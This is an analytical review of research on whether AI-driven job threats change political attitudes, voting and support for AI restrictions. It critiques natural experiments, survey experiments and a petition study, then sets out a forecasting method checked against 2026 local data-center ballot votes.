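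Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the same explanation differently and rejected it. They used estimates of how strongly each occupation had reacted to interest rates before 2020, and found that the sensitive occupations were mostly not those exposed to AI. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but hardly exposed to AI. After they accounted for this sensitivity, a gap of 18 percent remained for young workers.

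Neither test is decisive. Frank and colleagues' test attributes to interest rates any change in exposed occupations that tracked those rates, although AI use was spreading in the same months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' test relies on earlier rate changes that mainly affected goods-producing industries, so it may understate the effect of higher rates on software firms and other office employers.

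The two studies also measure different things. Unemployment claims record people who had a job and lost it, whereas the payroll study found a fall in hiring, and new graduates often can't claim. Both could be right if exposed jobs weakened in 2022 for ordinary reasons and young people's employment then fell further. The payroll data fit this account. Early in the pandemic, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It was back near its old level by November 2022 and has since fallen about 17 points below it. A return to normal would not explain this further fall. AI probably explains some of it, but nobody has shown how much.

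A better comparison group can solve only part of the problem. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) combines less exposed occupations into a synthetic group that stands in for the exposed ones. This helps if exposed and less exposed occupations already differed before the release, but not if higher interest rates kept hurting exposed occupations more afterwards.

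This objection matters less for studies of attitudes. Frank and colleagues point out that AI models had been improving steadily for years, but the number of people who knew about them jumped in November 2022. The date is therefore a reasonable marker of when the public began to think about AI, even though it is a poor marker of when AI began to affect jobs.

The earlier weakness matters more in longer comparisons. An accountant's job prospects were the same on 29 November as on 2 December, so they can't explain why people interviewed on those two days gave different answers. But differences in job prospects could explain why the political views of accountants and plumbers diverged between 2021 and 2024. Party loyalty could also explain it, since Bloom and Makridis find that American Democrats work in more exposed occupations than other people do. A comparison of exposed and unexposed workers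 is therefore partly a comparison of Democrats and Republicans. The advantage of a longer comparison is that more people have had time to hear about ChatGPT's release.

### Interviews in the days around the release

The comparison by Balcázar and colleagues is the shortest of the three. The latest public version appears to be slides from April 2024, marked as work in progress, but Antoniades and colleagues cite a 2025 manuscript that lists Balcázar as the only author.

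The researchers used two American surveys that were under way when ChatGPT came out. They studied about 3,000 people interviewed for the Cooperative Congressional Election Study within 2 days of the release and about 500 people interviewed for the General Social Survey within 15 days. They also used interviews from 2020 and 2021, and data on how often people in each local media market searched for ChatGPT.

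Most of the reported changes were among people with a college degree but no graduate degree. After the release, they favored more redistribution and were more supportive of union activity. They were also less supportive of gender equality at work and more inclined to put their own group first. Among less educated respondents, attitudes toward women and minorities became more discriminatory.

Nobody lost a job to ChatGPT in two days, so this design rules out actual job loss better than any other in the field. However, few respondents can have heard of ChatGPT by then. According to the slides, the early surge of interest involved about 10 million people, or about 4 percent of American adults if they all lived in the United States. Antoniades and colleagues found that television coverage of the technology lagged behind searches.

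A rough calculation shows that the survey could miss even a large effect on the few people who had heard of ChatGPT. Suppose half of the 3,000 people answered before the release and half after, on a question that divides the public evenly. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 3.6 percentage points between the two halves, so only a larger shift would count as significant. If 4 percent of the later group had heard of ChatGPT and nobody else reacted, 90 percent of those who had heard would have had to change their minds to move the average by 3.6 points (3.6 / 0.04 = 90).

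The 15-day window gives the news more time to spread, but with only 500 people the shift would have to be almost 9 points. Even if a quarter of the later group had heard the news, about 35 percent of those who had would have needed to change sides. The study's statistical controls would improve precision somewhat, but probably not enough to make such effects believable.

Other news from the same days bore directly on the same attitudes and could have moved them. On 30 November the House of Representatives voted to impose a contract on railroad workers to prevent a strike, and the day before, the Senate had passed a bill protecting same-sex marriage. The search data reduce this problem somewhat, because national news reached every media market, while interest in ChatGPT varied. But the markets with the most searches may have had more graduates or technology workers, who could also react differently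 to the other news.

Testing many outcomes also raises the risk of false positives. Balcázar and colleagues examined personal finances, public spending, women and minorities, unions, business, science and openness to other countries, in most cases separately for three levels of education. With 20 questions and three groups, a study would run 60 tests, and about three would look significant by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold. The researchers corrected for this, which many such studies don't do, but a correction covers only the tests included in it.

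The evidence for the first step of their proposed explanation is also weak. They argue that AI makes people feel vulnerable and that this changes their politics, but they found only a weak effect on how economically secure people felt. If the release raised support for redistribution by 3 points and perceived insecurity by half a point, each point of insecurity would have to raise support by 6 points to explain the whole increase, so another cause would be more likely.

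Evidence from another group also suggests that beliefs changed slowly. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys of local policymakers from 2022 and 2023 and finds no significant change in the risks and benefits they expected from AI. Local officials are not typical workers, and the questions covered AI's effects in general. Still, if their expectations barely changed after a year of publicity, a large change among ordinary voters within two days is hard to believe. By contrast, the Swiss teenagers who turned away from office apprenticeships had weeks to react and a practical reason to pay attention.

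The study is therefore best read as a source of hypotheses. One worth testing is that college graduates respond to AI by supporting both redistribution and their own group, a combination that would not be clearly left-wing or right-wing.

### British students in exposed fields

Inglese allowed much more time for the news to spread. He used the British Election Study's internet panel, which interviews the same people repeatedly, and selected respondents who were students before December 2022. To measure how exposed each of 18 fields of study was, he added up the following over 373 occupations:

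chance that a graduate of the field enters the occupation × the occupation's AI exposure × change in its job vacancies

He did this with three exposure scores and estimated two models. One compares the same students over time as their field's exposure changes. The other uses difference-in-differences to compare students in more and less exposed fields before and after the release. The table shows the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure. An asterisk marks significance at the 5 percent level.

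| Outcome | Model | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for redistribution (five-point scale) | Same students over time | 0.007 | 0.019* | 0.014* |
| | Difference-in-differences | 0.026 | 0.004 | 0.022* |
| Left–right position (0 is left, 10 is right) | Same students over time | −0.014 | −0.029* | −0.020* |
| | Difference-in-differences | −0.043 | 0.004 | −0.025 |
| Intention to vote Labour (percentage points) | Same students over time | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
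| | Difference-in-differences | −1.2 | 1.0* | 0.3 |

Most of the estimated shifts are toward redistribution and the left, but they are tiny. An effect of 0.02 on a five-point scale equals 2 students in 100 moving one step. The results also depend on the exposure score. Score 2 gives the strongest shift toward redistribution in the first model and almost none in the second, although the second estimate is too imprecise to rule out the first.

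The first model gives more significant results but is less convincing. It does not remove national trends, so if students moved left while measured exposure was rising, part of that shift would appear as an effect of AI. Such a trend is plausible because in the autumn of 2022, weeks before ChatGPT's release, the Conservative government's tax plans caused a financial crisis and Labour took a large lead in the polls.

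The second model removes any trend that students share. It has 15 estimates, including those for voting for the radical-right party Reform UK and for a question about whether ordinary people get their fair share. Two of the 15 are significant, and chance alone would produce about one. One of the two is the gain for Labour, which appears with only one score. Another score gives an estimate of similar size in the opposite direction.

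It's also unclear whether the students were responding to expectations. The exposure measure includes vacancies, so a field's score changes when employers look for more or fewer people. British vacancies could have fallen because of interest rates or the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom, and a student who sees fewer advertisements for graduate jobs may move left without thinking about AI. This is mainly a problem for the first model, since the second appears to use each field's exposure from before the release.

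The design also depends on students having known little before December 2022 about which fields AI would affect, and a good deal afterwards. Inglese argues convincingly that they knew little beforehand. To check what they knew afterwards, he ran a separate survey about job prospects in different fields, a useful check that most studies of automation lack. But the survey can't show that the students in the panel who moved left were the ones who had become more worried.

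Students were also among the heaviest users of ChatGPT, and using it may have changed their politics directly. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) links the release to more polarized positions and a milder tone on Reddit's largest political forum. If chatbots can change political argument in this way, a shift in students' opinions after 2022 might not come from fear for their careers.

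The most solid result, which Inglese treats as secondary, is the absence of a shift to Reform UK. The difference-in-differences estimates for its vote are all close to zero and precise enough to rule out a gain of more than about half a point for each standard deviation of exposure. Anelli and colleagues estimated a gain of 2.8 points for the European radical right from exposure to robots. The comparison is not quite fair, because few British students supported Reform to begin with, and the panel ends in 2024, when most of these students had barely started looking for work. Still, the results don't support the idea that AI pushed them toward the radical right in those two years. A small move to the left is possible, but the evidence for it is weak.

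### AI hiring and the 2024 presidential vote

Antoniades and colleagues report a much larger effect on voting than Inglese does. In counties where demand for AI skills rose by one standard deviation more, the change in the Democratic share of the presidential vote between 2020 and 2024 was 3.4 percentage points higher. Since the Democrats lost the 2024 election, this probably means that their share fell less in those counties.

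The finding concerns employers' adoption of AI, not fear of it. The researchers measured how the share of job advertisements that mention AI skills changed in each occupation and county, and weighted the changes by each occupation's share of the county's jobs in 2009. They argue that firms adopting AI were growing and hiring, so voters rewarded President Joe Biden's party, and that the new jobs attracted educated people, who tend to vote Democratic. The result did not change when they controlled for how often people in each county searched for AI online, which they take as evidence that awareness of AI was not the cause.

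The Democrats may have gained because voters were rewarding the president for a good local economy, in which case the same growth under a Republican president should have helped the Republicans. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, and their survey evidence fits it, since the rise in approval of Biden came from moderates and independents.

The evidence on migration is weaker than the researchers suggest. They followed about 5,900 people and found that those who moved to districts with more AI hiring were more likely to be highly educated than those who moved elsewhere. But the same table shows no sign that these movers were more likely to be liberals or Democrats, and new arrivals can't have raised the Democratic vote much unless they voted Democratic.

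A more basic problem is that the study may not capture the effect of ChatGPT. The researchers describe the change in AI hiring as a response to the release, but they measured that change from 2019 to 2023, and about three of those four years came before the release. Their list of AI skills includes machine learning and neural networks, but also Kubernetes, BigQuery and automated testing, which are ordinary tools for running software and storing data. A county could score highly because its employers were hiring programmers for reasons unrelated to generative AI. The results were similar when the researchers treated computer jobs differently, but every version used the same list of skills.

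The measure also differs from a standard shift-share measure because it uses changes in job advertisements within each county instead of national or foreign changes. If a new factory or the return of tourists after the pandemic lifts a county's economy, employers there may advertise more jobs of every kind, including AI jobs, and voters may reward the president. Where high interest rates hurt local technology firms, they could reduce both AI job advertisements and support for the president.

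To check for such problems, the researchers repeated the analysis for 2016 to 2020, before ChatGPT's release, when it should find no effect. The estimate for the Democratic vote share is small and not statistically significant. But counties with more AI hiring were 2.7 percentage points more likely to flip to the Democrats, a statistically significant difference. The researchers treat the test as a success, although the second result suggests that these counties were already changing politically.

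The vote data need checking too. According to the paper's summary statistics, the average county's Democratic share rose by 5 points between 2020 and 2024, and one county's rose by 71. Nationally, the Democratic share fell by about 3 points, and no county's share changed by close to 71. Either the data contain an error or the researchers defined vote share in an unusual way. Until they explain which, the 3.4-point figure deserves little confidence.

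The size of the effect is a reason to doubt that AI hiring caused it. One standard deviation is about one extra AI job per thousand advertised. In a county where 100,000 people vote, 3.4 points is 3,400 votes, far more than the people in those few jobs could cast. AI hiring is more likely a sign of something broader, such as a growing economy with many educated workers.

The study still supports the limited point that a new technology can bring investment and jobs to a place, which is easy to forget when reading research on robots and imports. Counties where employers wanted more AI skills were not the old manufacturing areas that robots and Chinese imports had hit, and nothing in the results suggests that their voters turned against the party in power. Job advertisements don't measure whether people in those counties feared AI.

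## Testing whether expected job loss raises support for AI restrictions

Few natural experiments test whether fear of job loss makes people want to restrict AI. The studies of robots, imports, coal mines and ChatGPT's release measured vote choice, turnout and support for redistribution. They did not measure support for AI restrictions, which is a separate question because a voter can want higher taxes on the rich without wanting limits on AI. Most of the evidence on restrictions comes from randomised experiments that compare the opinions of people who watched a video, read a statement or used a chatbot with the opinions of people who did not.

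Job fear leads to action against AI only when a worker expects a loss, blames AI for it, prefers restrictions on AI over compensation, and then acts. Few people may complete all four steps, even if each step is common. Suppose news about AI convinces 1,000 workers that they will lose their jobs. If half of them blame AI, half of those prefer restrictions over compensation, and a tenth of those act, 25 people act. The calculation leaves out people who want AI restricted for other reasons, such as a retired teacher who worries about her grandchildren's prospects.

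### Whether contact with AI makes people fear for their jobs

In *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia tested whether working with ChatGPT makes people more afraid. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who already had ChatGPT accounts. They asked about half to use the chatbot for three tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a difficult text. The others did the same tasks without it.

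Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the ChatGPT group did not become more afraid of losing their jobs. They also viewed AI more favorably, for themselves and for society, and were less likely to support government limits on it. Yet they placed themselves further to the left than the other group did and gave more support to progressive social policy.

The experiment could have missed a modest rise in job fear. With about 500 people in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of 6 percentage points on a question that divides people evenly. All the participants also had accounts, so many probably knew what ChatGPT could do before they started.

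People seem to change their beliefs about their own job mainly when the information they receive concerns that job. Lergetporer and colleagues found that German workers in highly automatable occupations raised their estimates after learning their occupation's automatability score. But when Battiston and colleagues showed people general political statements about automation and AI, they found no difference in how likely participants thought they were to lose their jobs.

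### Blaming trade, immigrants or machines

Workers who feel insecure may blame something other than automation. When the American National Election Studies, a survey of voters, asked people in 2016 to name the most important problem facing the country, only 3 of 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology. In the same survey, workers in occupations at higher risk of computerisation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want less immigration, even after controls for party, education and other traits.

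This correlation suggests misplaced blame but does not establish it. It doesn't show why the workers felt insecure, and many jobs that machines can do could also go to factories abroad. Controlling for import competition and for how easily a job could be moved overseas reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The same workers were not clearly more likely to want the government to discourage outsourcing, which is odd if they blamed foreign competition for their insecurity.

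In *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss*, Mutz (2021) ran two experiments that varied whether trade or automation seemed responsible for lost manufacturing jobs, and found that this had important consequences for people's opinions. Mutz also found that, as of 2018, American public debate mainly blamed trade.

Baobao Zhang, a political scientist then at MIT, ran three experiments that informed people about the jobs automation could take. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), people kept their views on trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was by far the greater threat to jobs. Haslberger and colleagues note that the information did change what people believed about automation. Opposition to immigration may therefore have rested on something other than its expected effect on jobs.

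The perceived cause of job loss also affects which remedy people want. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) point out that a better safety net could help manufacturing workers whether automation or offshoring took their jobs, but voters and politicians respond to the two very differently. Chaudoin and Mangini also found that people leaned more toward regulation when they learned that the automation technology was foreign-made. Americans might therefore accept limits on a Chinese AI model that they would reject for an American one.

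So far, people have been more tolerant of AI than of offshoring. In *Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment in which 6,000 Americans and Canadians judged scenarios with randomly varied features. The scenarios involved either generative AI or offshoring, along with changes in jobs and prices. The overall preference for AI was especially strong among American Democrats, while support for AI varied more among Republicans and Canadians. In every scenario, people cared at least as much about prices as about jobs.

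The finding on prices matters because a limit on AI could protect jobs while keeping prices higher. Suppose AI would cut the price of insurance by 10 percent and eliminate some clerks' jobs. A customer who isn't a clerk might oppose the limit to get cheaper insurance, even while believing that AI destroys jobs. The clerks would probably give more weight to their jobs.

Politicians may also gain less from promising to protect workers against technology than against offshoring. Battiston and colleagues cite work by Borwein and co-authors, who found that automation and AI did not increase support for candidates making such promises as offshoring did. Consistent with this, Chugunova and colleagues found that people thought layoffs caused by automation were harder to prevent than layoffs caused by trade.

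Some of the evidence on what people blame for job losses is old. By late 2024, 66 percent of Battiston and colleagues' control group expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, so few of them can have been overlooking technology's effect on jobs the way people did in 2016. But that question was about the future, and someone can expect AI to eliminate jobs while still blaming imports for past losses.

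### Restricting the technology or compensating workers

Even people who blame AI for job loss may prefer compensation to restriction. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego distinguishes policies that compensate workers for the risk of unemployment from policies that prevent technological change.

Most surveys find that people at greater risk from technology are more supportive of redistribution and benefits, but results for retraining are mixed, according to a review of earlier research by Haslberger and colleagues. Experiments, which rule out explanations such as low adaptability, find much weaker effects on support for compensation. In the experiment by Gallego and co-authors, information about technological risk raised support for slowing technological change but not for compensation.

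The most direct test with AI is an unpublished 2025 study by Anelli, Colantone, Gallego and Stanig, *What If You See It?*, which Battiston and colleagues summarise. Workers watched a video of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The video raised support for an automation tax and AI regulation but not for ordinary redistribution. Battiston and colleagues do not report how large the increase was.

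These experiments don't show that threatened workers prefer restriction to compensation. Suppose 60 percent of workers support higher unemployment benefits and 40 percent support an automation tax. If a video raises support for the tax to 46 percent and leaves support for benefits unchanged, benefits are still more popular. Some people also support both policies. More than half of respondents in the King's College survey backed each kind, so some must have backed both. To find out which policy people prefer, researchers would have to make them choose between the two.

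Some workers may prefer restrictions on AI to a basic income because money can't replace what they get from their work. Jacobs asked people in four countries how much guaranteed income they would accept to leave their job. One fifth said they would stay even if offered 120 percent of their salary, and the share was similar among low and high earners.

However, fear of AI seems to lower the compensation workers ask for. In Jacobs's survey, the income that workers would accept fell by two to four percentage points of their salary for each standard deviation of perceived threat from AI. One explanation is that a job is worth less to someone who expects to lose it anyway. In that case, fear of AI could make compensation more acceptable, at least to workers who are willing to take money.

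The evidence on compensation is mixed. In Golin and Rauh's experiment, bad news about automation risk made workers favor somewhat higher income taxes. But *No rage against machines* (Zhang, Berkman Klein Center, 2019) reports that raising awareness of workplace automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for future disruption.

### Why the experiments disagree

Four of the experiments measured support for both restriction and some form of compensation.

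| Experiment | What people saw or did | Support for restriction | Support for compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallego and co-authors | Read about technological risk | Rose for slowing technological change | Did not rise |
| Anelli and co-authors' videos | Watched a language model do their own core task | Rose for an automation tax and AI regulation | No change in redistribution |
| Haslberger and colleagues | Used ChatGPT for three general tasks | Fell for government limits on AI | Rose for progressive social policy |
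| Battiston and colleagues, pessimistic statement | Read a politician's warning about jobs | Rose slightly for constraints on technology companies | Rose slightly for redistribution |

The results of the videos and the ChatGPT tasks may differ because of whose work the machine was doing. A copywriter who watches a model write advertisements sees a competitor, but might see a useful tool after getting its help with an awkward email. The first experience could plausibly raise support for limits on AI, and the second could reduce it. But the two experiments also differed in timing and participants, and nobody has randomly assigned people from the same group to one experience or the other.

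Haslberger and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT users may have shifted to the left because they expected to benefit from AI themselves but worried about people who would not. This sociotropic concern would lead them to support both the technology and more help for those it displaces. The explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not preregister it, so it needs a separate test.

Some of the disagreement also comes from differences in the policies people were asked to judge. "AI regulation" can mean protecting jobs, protecting privacy or preventing accidents. A worker who fears replacement might want a tax on automation and care little about safety testing. Greater support for an automation tax is therefore stronger evidence that people want to protect jobs than greater support for AI regulation.

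How people learn about a threat may matter too. Haslberger and colleagues argue that reading about a technology often fails to change behavior even where real exposure to it does. That could explain why Zhang's experiments changed factual beliefs but not policy preferences, while the videos changed opinions on both taxes and regulation.

But real exposure does not always change policy opinions. In February 2023, researchers hired American workers through an online labor market and told them that either an algorithm or a staff member would assign them to a task. Some got the better-paid task they wanted, and others got one that paid $2 less. About 1,500 of them later answered a survey, which appeared to come from another employer, about whether governments should use algorithms to make decisions on matters like parole and food stamps.

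Having an algorithm as a boss made no difference to those answers, even among workers it had denied the better task. It did make them less satisfied with the assignment, and they put less effort into it. What the workers read had more effect on their opinions. Those who rated experts' positive comments about AI were more supportive of its use several days later than those who rated comments about fashion.

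The experiment is only indirect evidence about fear of job loss, because no worker was at risk of being replaced and the worst outcome was missing out on $2. The workers may also have seen no connection between a hiring algorithm and government decisions on parole. Still, the experiment shows that people can resent how AI treats them at work without wanting less of it in public life.

Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered an experiment, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, that could settle part of the disagreement. They planned to show each of 1,500 people one of three videos, about how technology can replace workers, how it can make workers more productive, or an unrelated economic idea. The survey measures job expectations and support for redistribution and AI regulation. If the replacement video raises both fear and support for regulation while the productivity video raises neither, that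 would be good evidence that expected job loss increases support for regulation. But the evidence would be about technology in general, because the videos are not specific to each person's occupation.

### Job fear compared with ideology, trust and other risks

Expected job loss is one of many reasons to want AI regulated. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the US in December 2025. People who saw AI as a high risk, and people who knew more about it, were more likely to agree that it requires regulation. Political ideology, trust in government and trust in technology companies made no clear difference.

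Occupation made no clear difference either. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that worry about job displacement is widespread rather than confined to certain groups of workers. Alternatively, support for regulation may have little to do with work. Occupation also poorly predicts what people expect.

Support for regulation also rose with age. This suggests that fear of losing one's own job is not the main reason for it, since people near retirement have fewer years of pay at stake. Older people may be worried about their children's work, or about matters unrelated to jobs.

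The survey's conjoint experiment supports the same conclusion. People chose between pairs of imaginary regulations for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, some of which put safety first and others innovation. They chose safety proposals about 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. That gap was about four times as large as the one between government regulation and self-regulation by companies.

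This figure understates how strongly people preferred safety, because some pairs contained two safety proposals or two innovation proposals. If the survey drew each feature at random with equal odds, the 12-point gap means people chose safety over innovation about 62 percent of the time when a pair contained one of each.

That preference was about equally strong in all three areas. If fear of job loss were the main reason for it, the preference should have been strongest for AI in the workplace. People also did not clearly favor either government or technology companies as the regulator of workplace AI, although they favored government in policing and warfare. Workers who wanted the state to protect their jobs would presumably have chosen government.

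People who expected AI to affect them personally favored safety more strongly. That expectation is the survey's closest measure of fear of job loss, but being affected could also mean losing privacy or getting better medical care. Perceived risk and support for regulation are also both opinions from the same survey, so a general dislike of AI could explain both.

These results suggest that people can support AI regulation without fearing for their jobs, and that job fear does not clearly predict support better than other perceived risks do. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, similarly argue that self-interest and concern for society probably both matter. Job fear may still have a larger effect on support for policies aimed at employment, such as an automation tax, which the seven-country survey did not include.

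### From opinions to signatures

Unlike most researchers, Battiston and colleagues gave people a way to act on their opinions. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy. A control group of 3,304 read no political message. The others read a statement in which an invented politician promised to promote automation and AI (the optimistic version), to protect workers from them (the pessimistic version), or to do both (the balanced version).

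In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. All respondents were then offered a choice of three petitions on the website Change.org, with texts that matched the three statements. In the control group, 45 percent said they would sign one, with 17 percent choosing the pessimistic petition, 16 percent the balanced one and 12 percent the optimistic one. The 45 percent includes people who wanted the government to promote AI, so it does not measure support for restricting AI.

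Across the sample, about 43 percent said they would sign a petition, and about 3 percent, or roughly 340 people, did. Just over half of the signers chose the balanced petition and 36 percent chose the pessimistic one, so only about 1 percent of all respondents signed a petition devoted to protecting workers. Supporters of the optimistic petition seem to have been the least likely to follow through, since it drew about a quarter of the promises in the control group but only 12 percent of the signatures.

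Inconvenience may explain part of the gap between promises and signatures. The survey company did not let the researchers put the petition link next to the question, so respondents saw it only at the end and then had to sign on another website. But respondents had also just spent time thinking about AI, which makes them more likely to sign than someone who comes across a petition by chance. The researchers calculate that the same signing rate across the US population would produce 6.8 million signatures, but few campaigns could show a petition to every adult under such favorable conditions.

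The pessimistic political statement raised the share of people who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one raised it by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Since the statements did not change how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs, concern about other people's jobs explains these shifts better than self-interest does.

Support for specific policies changed less, which suggests that a politician could convince voters that something must be done about AI without convincing them to restrict it. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for constraints on large technology companies and for redistribution. More people wanted to tax robots after reading the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one, but neither group differed significantly from the control group.

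The statements also did not make people more willing to act. The optimistic statement reduced the share willing to sign any petition by 3.0 percentage points, and the balanced one by 3.5. The pessimistic statement, which was the closest to an anti-AI campaign message, had no significant effect, and the margin of error rules out an increase of more than about 3 points. The claim in the study's title, that politicizing AI reduces the potential for mobilization, therefore holds for only two of the three statements.

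The statements may have failed to mobilize people because they mostly affected those without strong convictions. The pessimistic statement increased concern about job losses mainly among people who started out optimistic, and the drop in willingness to sign came from people with no clear opinion beforehand. A person who has just begun to worry about AI may answer a survey question differently without being ready to sign anything in public.

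People over 65 were an exception, as the pessimistic statement raised their willingness to sign a petition by 6.7 points, although most people of that age have no job to lose. The researchers examined many groups, so this result could be due to chance. If the effect is real, the most willing supporters of campaigns about AI and jobs may be retired people, who also vote more regularly than the young.

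In a follow-up survey of 2,991 participants a couple of months later, people who had read different statements no longer differed in the policies they supported. Half said they had been politically active on the subject or would be, but mostly by discussing it with family, friends and colleagues. The researchers could not link signatures on Change.org to the statement each person had read, so the experiment shows only how the statements affected promises to sign, not actual signing.

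Fear of AI may also discourage people from taking part in politics. Jacobs found that workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more inclined to think the system is rigged. This link was strongest among those who valued their work for its purpose, its company or its status. The finding is a correlation. People who think the system is rigged could also cast a protest vote as easily as stay home, as the different responses to robots in Europe and the United States suggest.

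A single statement from an invented politician with no party is also a weak substitute for a real campaign. Unions, parties and local groups repeat their message for months and ask people in person to act, and a ballot on a nearby data center offers a specific decision to influence. The petition experiment is therefore better evidence of how people respond to a message about AI than of how they respond to an organisation that opposes AI.

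## Forecasting public backlash from the estimates

In 2026, dozens of American towns and counties voted on whether to restrict data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI, and nearly all chose to restrict them. These voters only had to mark a ballot, whereas people in the petition experiment had to sign on another website, and few did. The studies of robots, coal mines and ChatGPT would have been little help in predicting the results, but earlier local votes would have helped a great deal. However, votes on data centers don't reliably show what people will do if they expect AI to take their jobs, so a forecast of backlash needs both kinds of evidence.

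### Six steps to a forecast

1. Name an observable outcome and a date. Nobody can check a forecast of "growing anger at AI", but anyone can check whether a state taxes automation by the end of 2027, whether a party passes 20 percent in a given election, or whether a union's next contract limits the use of AI.
2. Start from a base rate, meaning how often that outcome has occurred in similar cases.
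3. Estimate how many people will change their expectations, and by how much.
4. Multiply by an effect size, such as the points of support a party gains for each point of expected job risk.
5. Discount the result for differences between AI and the shock that produced the effect size.
6. Widen the range to allow for errors in all of these numbers.

Suppose AI raises the expected risk of job loss by 20 percentage points among 30 percent of voters, and a party that wants to restrict AI gains 0.2 points of support for each point of risk. The party's support rises by 20 × 0.2 = 4 points within that group, and by 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 points among all voters. If similar parties usually get 10 percent, the central forecast is 11.2 percent.

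These inputs are invented, and at least two of them may be too high. A 20-point rise would double the average risk that American workers reported to Hartley and colleagues. No study gives a clean estimate of how expected job risk affects votes. When workers in Golin and Rauh's experiment read about a risk higher than their own estimate, their preferred income tax rate rose by at most about 0.08 points for each point of difference. If votes responded that weakly, the party would gain less than half a point overall.

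The gain could be larger if the concern is sociotropic, because people can worry about the economy without having an exposed job. If the whole electorate's expected risk rises by 20 points and the effect per point is the same, the party gains 4 points instead of 1.2. But 65 percent of Americans already see a high risk that AI will eliminate many jobs, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). If only the other 35 percent can still become more worried, the gain falls to 1.4 points. The direction of the political shift is also uncertain, since Europeans who worry about the collective risk lean toward the populist right, while those who feel personally threatened lean left.

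To put a range around the 1.2 points, suppose each of the three inputs could plausibly be from half to double its central value. Multiplying the three low values gives 0.15 points and multiplying the three high values gives 9.6, but all three inputs are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the range is about 0.4 to 4 points.

### How AI differs from robots and coal mines

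Most of the effect sizes come from places that lost factory or mining jobs, but many educated workers are exposed to AI. In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay in Free Systems, the political scientist Andy Hall describes the common view that AI will mainly displace educated, urban, young people who mostly vote Democratic. If 70 percent of an exposed group already support the party that wants restrictions, that party can win over only the remaining 30 percent. An effect size from a group in which 90 percent could still switch would then have to be cut to about a third. Hall doubts that the losses will follow this pattern, because complex jobs combine many tasks and may be harder to automate fully than simple ones.

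AI also spreads across regions more evenly than coal closures did. Hall notes that five states account for roughly half of American use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and have 38 percent of the working-age population. Saunders writes in *AIPolitics 15* that this concentration has been declining. Evenly spread losses are less visible in any one town, and in the American coal counties votes shifted only where local losses were large. An evenly spread response would also be hard to detect by comparing regions.

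Faster automation could make the response larger. Robots spread over decades, so many workers retired before a robot could replace them. If AI takes over the same amount of work in five years, more people will lose their jobs in mid-career. Most economists don't expect this. Hall reports a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which economists forecast unemployment of around 5 percent, and only 6 percent in 2030 if AI advances rapidly.

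People also have a clearer target for blame with AI than they did with robots, because AI comes from well-known companies and some of their leaders predict heavy job losses. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has warned that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within five years. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, thinks such warnings have added to public anxiety (reported in Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

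No formula combines these differences. A forecaster who thinks the small number of persuadable voters matters most might halve the estimate to 0.6 points. If that discount could also be wrong by a factor of two, the range becomes about 0.15 to 2.4 points. Even that range excludes the possibility that AI moves votes the other way. Antoniades and colleagues argue that AI adoption helped the party in power by improving local economies, although their data have serious problems.

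### What earlier votes would have predicted

Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 41 local contests over data centers on 3 November 2026. The side opposing development won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and 12 partial ones, and defeated 13 measures that favored development. The opposing side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centers.

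A forecaster could have come close using only the six local measures that voters had decided earlier in the year. Opponents of data centers won all six. A simple rule for short records adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss, which gives seven wins out of eight, or 87.5 percent. That predicts about 36 wins in 41 contests.

The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the result, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 87.5 percent for every contest scores 0.034, while a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25.

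The 41 contests are weaker evidence than they look, because they weren't independent. According to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 21 of them were in Ohio, and a change in the national mood could have shifted all the results in the same direction. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so a town without one may be less hostile. But 71 percent of Ohioans in an October poll favored a temporary ban on new data centers, so the hostility isn't confined to places that voted.

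Results also depended on the type of ballot question. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, used a broader count of 47 measures on the same day, of which the restricting side won 46. (Ballotpedia's total is also 46 of 47, but it covers the whole year; see McCauley (2026), *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*.) The restricting side averaged 81 percent in advisory votes on whether people wanted data centers, 79 percent in votes on a specific project, and only 51 percent on procedural rules that never mentioned data centers.

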